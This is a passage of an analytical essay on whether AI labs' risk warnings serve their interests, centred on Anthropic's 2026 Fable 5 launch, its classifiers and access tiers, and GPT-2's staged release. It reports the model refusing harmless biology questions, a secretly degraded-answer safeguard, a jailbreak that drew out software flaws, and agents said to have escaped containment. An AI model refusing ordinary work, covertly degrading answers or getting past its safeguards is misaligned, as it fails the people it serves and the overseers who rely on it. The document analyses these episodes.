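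The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who truly feared AI, and his bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation protected their companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen had an interest too, because his firm invests in start-ups that such regulation might burden. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies' complaints about capture and cite Andreessen's as an example. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear.

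The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a more careful version of the argument. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that companies may ally with them out of shared concern, but it worries that the result could be rules that cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. It also notes that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. A company in such a market, it says, might rather have a law that slows its competitors than pay for another round of competition.

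Wei and colleagues looked for evidence of regulatory capture in 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. They spoke with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that developed general-purpose models. They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By this definition, a company that lobbies for a rule and profits from it has not captured policy if the rule is good for the public.

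Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and they worried less about strict rules. Some cited attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models or raising the amount of computing power at which stricter duties began. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies gain influence through agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems politicians discuss. Public warnings by famous executives could have that effect. But the interviews are a small and now rather old sample, from early 2024, and they record experts' suspicions more than lobbyists' actions.

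Later research also found companies working mostly against regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the large AI companies' control over public discussion and regulation as a threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the research found companies resisting oversight by lobbying and by retaliating against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. This is regulatory capture in the broad sense, but it looks very different from Andreessen's picture of executives asking for a licence their competitors cannot afford.

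One can find out which picture fits a particular lab by checking who would have paid to comply with each bill it supported or opposed. If the capture argument is right, the lab should favour rules it can afford more easily than its rivals can. If it campaigned for strict duties on itself and exemptions for small developers, that would be evidence against the argument.

### A few companies as gatekeepers

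An honest warning can still give a company too much power. When a developer offers a model only to customers it approves, it decides which banks, hospitals and governments may use an ability that others lack. For example, if it approves one of two firms that check software for security flaws and ignores the other, the first can examine a client's code overnight while the second still needs a month. The second firm may lose its clients without having done anything wrong, and it can appeal only to the developer.

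In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of spreading fear that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was giving away open-weight models at the time, so LeCun's view suited his employer. Luccioni and LaCroix, who don't sell models, share part of his worry. They think treating AI as an unprecedented threat gives industry insiders authority that belongs to the public, and turns decisions about energy and working conditions into questions for engineers.

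The concentration argument assumes that the technology is useful enough for losing access to do real damage, and that the people excluded have no good substitute. The second assumption gets weaker with time. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, as Epoch AI estimated, no developer can keep an ability to itself for very long, though six months may still be long enough to win a market or break into many computers.

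If a developer wants power more than safety, it will probably keep access narrow even after it has good safeguards, favour its investors and partners, or use the withheld model to compete with its own customers. The case for suspecting this motive is much weaker if the developer opens the model as soon as the safeguards work, or lets an outside body decide who gets access. Critics also have to say who should decide instead. A government that approved users would hold even more concentrated power than a company, and releasing the model to everyone would also give it to criminals.

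### Attention drawn from present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has made a similar complaint. Both are concerned about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Their argument assumes that talk of catastrophe takes up some of the limited attention of the public and politicians, and that companies therefore face less pressure over present harms. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls existential risks "wishful worries", a phrase the historian David Brock used for problems it would be nice to have.

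Luccioni and LaCroix apply the argument to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. They argue that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" made a corporate security failure look like a quirk of the technology, when people could have judged it by the usual standards of product safety and cybersecurity. Their complaint is more about blame than attention, which the incident received plenty of. Someone who reads that an agent escaped may not ask who built the system meant to contain it.

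Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres connect the fear of catastrophe with a set of movements they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the older movements hoped that technology would let people overcome biological limits, live far longer and settle space, and singularitarians expected superhuman AI to transform the world. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend partly from eugenics, and that they lead believers to treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) as the most important event in history, whether it brings utopia or extinction. *Research as Resistance* (2025) reports that Torres also argues that longtermism harms humanity's long-term survival by putting new technology ahead of tangible threats to human life.

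The TESCREAL critique helps explain why enthusiasts and alarmists so often come from the same circles, but it is less useful for judging whether a warning is correct. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the objection that preventing an AI disaster would be worthwhile whatever else the people involved believed. It also notes that critics of TESCREAL admit they are uncertain how many AI developers hold these views. Another objection it records is that the critique lumps distinct ideas together. An effective altruist who buys bednets and rejects longtermism, for example, has little in common with someone who hopes to upload his mind to a computer.

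Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the diversion argument into its supposed effects, including more hype, more investment and politicians focusing on future AI. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts from present harms. They accept, for example, that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk in September 2024.

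They conclude that the evidence does not support the diversion argument, though they grant that some trade-offs between present and future risks are likely. Part of their case is that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, but it might have grown more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

An experiment can make the missing comparison, at least for public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 people from the United States and 1,500 from Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read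 none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though under the diversion argument concern about those harms should have fallen. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, the 0.12 rise could easily have been chance.

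In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after the correction. There was no such drop in the larger third study, where participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about politicians and funders, because a participant can rate both dangers highly while a senator with one hearing to schedule has to choose. They also didn't measure the effects of years of such coverage. To support the diversion argument, critics would have to find cases where officials or foundations dropped work on present harms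 to work on catastrophe.

### Honest exaggeration

People can exaggerate a danger without an ulterior motive. Bristow and colleagues list the usual complaints about researchers who fear catastrophe: they come from similar backgrounds, put probabilities on disasters without enough evidence, and rely on a doubtful comparison with nuclear weapons. These complaints could all be true of researchers who are completely honest.

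Selection alone could produce a bias. Suppose a thousand researchers make estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that vary widely but are right on average. Those with the highest estimates have the most reason to leave other work for AI safety. People with very low estimates presumably choose other careers, where they aren't asked to speak publicly about the risk. The field would then overestimate the danger on average, even if every member had reasoned carefully.

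The size of the possible loss also matters. If missing a real catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to raise the alarm whenever the chance of catastrophe is above roughly one in a thousand. At that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false, but the people who raised them would have acted reasonably so long as they stated the odds. They exaggerate if they say "this is coming" when they only know that "we cannot rule this out". Journalists looking for a headline may also exaggerate a warning in this way.

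People also scrutinise a story less when it fits what they already expect. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that attacked its own operator for interfering with its mission. He later said he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. By then the story had spread widely, no doubt helped by the many people who had been predicting such behaviour.

If the warnings are honest mistakes, people with nothing to gain should make the same mistakes as people with shares in a lab, and both should revise their claims when tests contradict them. This explanation would look weaker if testers who began as sceptics and had trained elsewhere kept finding the dangers that the labs described. The explanation also overlaps with the arguments about profit. An engineer whose savings are in her employer's stock may sincerely believe that the company is building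 the most powerful technology in history, and may not look very hard for reasons to doubt it.

### Where the arguments conflict

Under the marketing argument, a company wants customers to believe that its product is powerful but safe enough to buy, while under the capture argument, it wants politicians to believe that the product is too dangerous for just anyone to make. The same announcement reaches both audiences. Swoboda and colleagues note that playing up future risks could backfire on companies by making politicians and the public want more regulation now. Restricting a model also reduces sales, so it would be an odd way to advertise unless the publicity sells the company's other products or raises its share price.

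Critics also disagree about whether fear weakens or strengthens regulation. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, existential fears reinforce calls for unregulated progress. The R Street Institute thinks these fears lead to too much regulation, and would prefer to leave much of the work to private standard-setters and insurers. Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to enforce accountability and make better use of existing regulation.

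Bristow and colleagues suggest that companies can appear to welcome regulation by asking for rules on future systems that might threaten humanity, while avoiding rules on copyright, privacy or pay that would affect them today. If so, the rules a company requests should differ visibly from the rules that would cost it money.

Critics disagree more deeply about whether the fear is sincere. Gebru suspects investors of using fear as a diversion, while the TESCREAL critique she developed with Torres portrays many of the same people as believers. Andreessen allows for both by separating sincere "Baptists" from self-interested "bootleggers", but Amodei could fit either group. He signed the Giving What We Can pledge long before he had a company to promote, and he now runs one worth more than a trillion dollars. A critic who accuses him of both cynical marketing and fanatical belief is giving two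 different explanations for his warnings, and evidence that he believes the warnings counts against the charge of cynical marketing.

### What an interest can prove

If a lab were shown to profit from its warnings, they would be weaker evidence of danger, but they could still be true. Swoboda and colleagues examine popular arguments against existential risk from AI. Some of their points apply to the claim that people with a stake in a warning must be wrong, although they do not single out that claim.

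The heads of the leading AI labs signed the 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society who had no AI company to profit from. The labs' commercial interests do not explain those other signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, said that he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Outsiders can be wrong too, and they may have taken some of their ideas from the labs.

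Swoboda and colleagues also observe that industries with a dangerous product have usually played the danger down, as tobacco and energy companies did. This makes the labs' warnings harder to dismiss as normal corporate behaviour. But the comparison has limits, because a customer may well buy a model for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, whereas the cancer risk of cigarettes doesn't help sell them.

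People who deny the danger have interests too. Andreessen invests in companies that strict rules could hurt, LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Nick Clegg ran Meta's global affairs when he dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculation. Having an interest does not make a claim false. If it did, the labs' warnings and their critics' reassurances would both be false, which is impossible because they contradict each other. The same standard applies to defenders of the warnings. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. That connection is a good reason to check their reasoning rather than reject it unread.

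Knowing who profits from a claim can help outside testers with limited time decide what to check first. A company about to sell shares has most reason to overstate the abilities that impress investors, so testers might begin with the hacking skills it boasts about. If a company hopes to avoid a safety law, they might begin with the accidents it barely mentions, because it has most reason to understate the failures that would justify the law.

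## How a judgement of danger becomes a limit on access

Anthropic and OpenAI have written policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to offer without restrictions. Staff define a dangerous ability in advance, test whether a new model has it and judge what the results mean. They then choose safeguards and decide which customers may use the model without those safeguards. A company could exaggerate the danger or make an honest mistake at any of these steps. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the process in practice, and users, outside researchers and the US government all challenged the outcome within days.

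### Writing the thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists these thresholds in a table beside the protections each requires. For chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones.

Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In the new version, it described this threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers found the wording unclear because it could also have meant making researchers twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its log of policy changes that progress itself would have to double in speed. That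 is a higher bar, because researchers might write code twice as fast and still spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, sets two levels for each kind of danger. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, argues that this commits the company to rather little, because the framework barely describes the tests or how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

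The companies can also change their own thresholds. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the change would better track the threat that concerned it. Two weeks later it launched Fable 5 and judged that the underlying model did not reach the revised threshold. The timing does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the May revision, so anyone can compare the old and new wording, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the model would have reached the old threshold.

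### Testing the model and judging the result

Tests for dangerous abilities usually stop short of measuring the danger itself, because it would be irresponsible to build a weapon with a model's help to see if it worked. One of Anthropic's tests used a task from gene therapy, in which doctors deliver genes into the body inside a modified virus. The testers asked models to predict how particular genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They used unpublished designs from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company's new model outperformed specialised protein models without training specific to the task.

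The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But using one as a weapon takes much more than predicting whether its shell will assemble, and the test cannot show how much a model would help with the rest. Anthropic's staff had to judge that from many partial results. The *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

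Anthropic had described a similar difficulty in February. It concluded that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, by contrast, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that a model called Astra had Critical hacking abilities.

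A company may restrict a model because its tests were too poor to rule out a danger, when better tests would have shown the model to be harmless. Poor tests can also miss a danger. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic prompting techniques that bring out more of a model's ability.

The companies make the final decisions. According to The Decoder, an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management decides. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained some power to check the company's work. It can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, must approve the reviewers, and is entitled to regular briefings, but none of these powers lets it veto a release.

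Outsiders also test some models before launch. METR's tests supported Anthropic's finding that the new model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to get around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking and made progress within what Anthropic called a brief testing window. Anthropic published that result although it was unflattering. Such tests are better evidence than the company's own word, but a tester with little time may miss things a patient attacker would find.

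### Harm added, less protection gained

Even an accurate test of what a model can do does not settle whether the company should restrict it. That also depends on the marginal risk, or added harm, of releasing it. Many dangerous abilities help people protect themselves too, so the protection must come off the harm. And if others will soon offer the same ability, a restriction matters only until they do. For a model that a company might either sell to everyone or limit to approved defenders, the calculation is roughly:

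net harm of general release = (H − P) × T

H is the extra damage attackers would do each month, P is the extra damage newly admitted defenders would prevent each month, and T is the number of months before others offer the same ability.

Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software that no other tool can. If the company sold it to everyone, attackers would do an extra $30 million of damage a month, while hospitals and security firms outside the approved group would use it to prevent $18 million a month. Both figures are invented. Restricting the model would then avoid $12 million of net damage a month. Measurements in 2026 put open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. At that lag, the restriction would avoid between $48 million and $84 million of net damage before an open-weight model caught up.

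The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the company had overestimated the attackers' damage and the true figure were $15 million, the restriction would cause $3 million of net harm a month. A fairly modest exaggeration could make a harmful restriction look sensible. If existing tools could already find nine-tenths of the same flaws, H and P would fall to about $3 million and $1.8 million, and the restriction would avoid at most $8.4 million over seven months.

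T is uncertain too. The lag measured across many general tasks may be shorter or longer than the lag for one particular ability. A rival company might sell the same ability next month, or restrict it as well. Some attackers will wait, so the restriction only postpones their attacks unless the approved defenders use the time to repair the software.

Anthropic applied the idea of marginal risk in a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw that month, a jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security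 scanner detects Log4Shell.

The calculation so far leaves out a model's ordinary uses, such as writing code. If withholding the invented model also cost the public $15 million a month in those uses, the restriction would do more harm than good. A company can avoid most of that loss by selling the model to everyone and blocking only its dangerous abilities, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5.

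### One model with several levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them find and repair flaws in important software. On 9 June it launched two versions of a successor, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model but different safeguards.

| Who could use the model | Which safeguards Anthropic lifted | Status at launch |
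|---|---|---|
| The general public (Fable 5) | None | Available |
| Approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Mythos 5) | Cybersecurity | Available through Project Glasswing |
| Selected biology researchers | Biology and chemistry | Planned |

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. If one detects a request in a sensitive area, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, these visible safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing one. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It admitted that this hurt its relationships with customers.

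Anthropic charged the same for both versions, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. That counts a little against the idea that it was using danger to create a premium product, although access to Mythos may have helped it win customers in other ways. Anthropic also limited access because it expected more demand than it could serve. It planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge subscribers for their usage.

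According to Anthropic, fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered the classifiers, and Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. The rate varies widely between users, from novelists who might never trigger a classifier to biologists who might trigger one all day.

### Harmless questions about biology

Fable 5 refused to answer a user who asked it, "Tell me about mitochondria", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, could not get the model to respond even to "hello". He suspected his earlier conversations about biology were the cause. He called it a nightmare for one company to decide which questions people may ask.

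Anthropic had expected complaints when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, explains that Anthropic did this deliberately because it could not yet reliably tell dangerous biology from ordinary research. People who make live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

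Even a much more precise classifier than the one Anthropic launched would block many harmless questions, because malicious ones are so rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that people ask a model one million biology questions, of which ten are malicious. The classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. On average, the results would be:

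| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious questions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless questions | about 20,000 | about 979,990 | 999,990 |

Only about one in 2,100 blocked questions is malicious. The safeguard therefore looks like a mistake to nearly everyone it blocks, and they are right about their own case.

The precaution may still be worth having. Suppose that a worse answer costs a harmless user $5, and that each malicious question, if answered, has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The 20,000 false alarms then cost users $100,000, while stopping 9.5 malicious questions avoids an expected $9.5 million of damage. The precaution is easily justified in this example, but the public gets worse answers every day and never sees the harm that was prevented.

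With the same numbers, replacing the classifier with a ban on all biology questions would do more harm than good. The ban would prevent another $500,000 of expected damage by stopping the half a malicious question that the classifier misses on average, but it would also turn away 980,000 more harmless questions, at a cost of $4.9 million. A company without a good classifier, as Anthropic was in June, has to choose between a ban, a delay and an unprotected release. A ban is then better than an unprotected release, because it costs users about $5 million and avoids $10 million of expected damage. But the result would reverse if the chance of disaster were a third as large, and nobody knows that chance to within a factor of three.

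A determined attacker can rephrase a blocked question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier is therefore less protective than its 95 percent block rate suggests, unless the company also notices repeated attempts from the same account. False alarms mostly affect certain users, such as a virologist, who may find the model useless for her work, while a student who asks about photosynthesis may never see one.

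Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. It reported that biology questions then triggered the weaker model about 85 percent less often in its tests. In the invented example, such a cut would leave about 3,000 false alarms if the classifier still caught as many malicious questions. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally stop dangerous and ambiguous research, but it did not publish how often the new version failed to do so.

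Patients, students and doctors gained most. Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development because a weaker model still answered questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design in its place. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers approved professionals looser safeguards, but it leaves Anthropic to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist.

### Hidden limits on AI research

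Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users were not told about. When they asked for help with frontier AI development, such as designing the chips and software used to train large models, Anthropic made Fable 5 itself less effective instead of passing them to a weaker model. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the original system card's description of this safeguard the day after the launch.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's list of methods. Anthropic could alter the user's request before the model processed it, nudge the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or adjust a small share of its trained parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

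The passage that Willison quotes shows that Anthropic did include the restriction in the model's documentation, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that it had not. But a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model was bad at the task, had made an ordinary mistake or was under the restriction. She might pay for the answer, build on it and publish a misleading comparison with other models. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told the Wall Street Journal that the restriction had met with "uniform disdain". Dean Ball, a research fellow who writes about AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile".

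A visible block shows people which wording to avoid, which is a practical reason for secrecy. The same reason could apply to the safeguards on hacking and biology, but Anthropic made those visible.

Anthropic's reasons for having the safeguard at all were also less specific than its reasons for restricting biology. It worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate protections, but admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, while its own staff used Mythos 5 for engineering and AI research. Of all Fable 5's restrictions, this one had the most obvious commercial benefit and the least direct evidence of danger. Critics who suspect Anthropic of using safety to hold back competitors have a better case here than with biology, where the blocked users were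 mostly customers. But someone who sincerely feared a race among careless developers would have wanted the same restriction.

Anthropic ended the secrecy within days and apologised, telling Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It updated the system card on 11 June, and requests that triggered the safeguard began to pass visibly to Opus 4.8, but the restriction stayed. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* complains that Anthropic had only made the throttling transparent, and presents the episode as evidence that the company wants control of the technology. The transparency did matter, because a researcher who knows that a weaker model has answered can discard the result or use another company's model, and people outside Anthropic can now count how often the safeguard blocks harmless work.

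### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because of an order from the US government. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order, which required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States.

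The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not directly bar.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model into identifying several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard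 would halt nearly all new releases by frontier labs.

Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had added any danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese competitor Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic said its classifiers had a deliberate "safety margin" that blocked many requests it thought were probably harmless, and that the Amazon researchers had bypassed blocks within this margin without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it.

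Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which was losing business and had a strong reason to play down the flaw. Outsiders with the Amazon report could at least check its claim about the other models. The government did not publish a comparable case for the order. It already had other legal disputes with Anthropic, so some people will suspect retaliation, but those disputes alone do not establish why officials acted. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. That request suggests they were worried about more than one company.

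The US government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the public model. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the public lost the model for 18 days and got back a more restrictive version, with almost no gain in safety.

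The withdrawal is poor evidence that Anthropic uses fear to restrict access, because the company opposed the order and argued that the danger was small. But its earlier warnings about Mythos may have made officials quicker to act, and it had supported giving government the power to block unsafe releases. It objected to this use of power because it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. A critic could fairly ask why Anthropic's own decisions about access should not have to meet a similar standard.

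### Looser limits in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, together with a restricted Mythos 5.1. It reported in their system card that the new models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in its tests of hacking ability. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky requests as Fable 5, but the new model allowed some searches for software flaws that Fable 5 had blocked. Programmers could therefore use it for more of the work of securing their own code.

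A company that wanted to reserve such abilities for approved customers would have had little reason to give the public more of them just as the model became more capable. The change fits Anthropic's promise in June to narrow the safeguards as they improved. It also fits a simpler commercial motive, since false alarms annoy paying customers and other companies' models could already find many of the same flaws.

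## Earlier warnings and what happened afterwards

Anthropic's leaders have been warning about dangerous models since 2019, when several of them still worked at OpenAI. Critics often treat those warnings as false alarms. Journalists and opponents have often retold the warnings in stronger terms, so a fair check has to establish what each one claimed, how confident the people behind it were, and when they expected the danger to arrive.

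### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On familiar topics such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

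The announcement did not mention extinction and gave no probability or date for any of the harms. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and gain time for discussion.

Retellings exaggerated OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. The Next Web mocked OpenAI for treating a text generator as an "existential threat" on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. The Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse, in a headline that RubicOnline (2026) recalled when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. James Czerniawski, writing in The Blaze (2026), correctly lists OpenAI's concerns as fake news, impersonation and spam, but objects that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization", though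 OpenAI had not predicted that it would. Even The Decoder's more sympathetic *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes OpenAI as declaring the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

Critics are right to count GPT-2 as part of Anthropic's history. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the seven people credited with the announcement. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* reports that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. Clark, the policy director, defended the staged release before Congress in June 2019. Amanda Askell helped write an update in May, and Tasha McCauley, who later voted to dismiss Sam Altman, commented on a draft.

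OpenAI released the model in four steps:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the full model |
| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger versions to selected research partners |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |

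Between these steps, OpenAI's partners studied whether the fears were justified. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the result probably overstates what the model could do on its own. OpenAI said in August that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

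In a later Cornell survey, however, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August and 6.07 for the one before. Withholding the full model was therefore preventing very little extra deception, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release it.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no instances of misuse, though it acknowledged that some may have gone unnoticed. Machine-written text was hard to spot. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would have to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, while its own caught about 95 percent of the full model's text.

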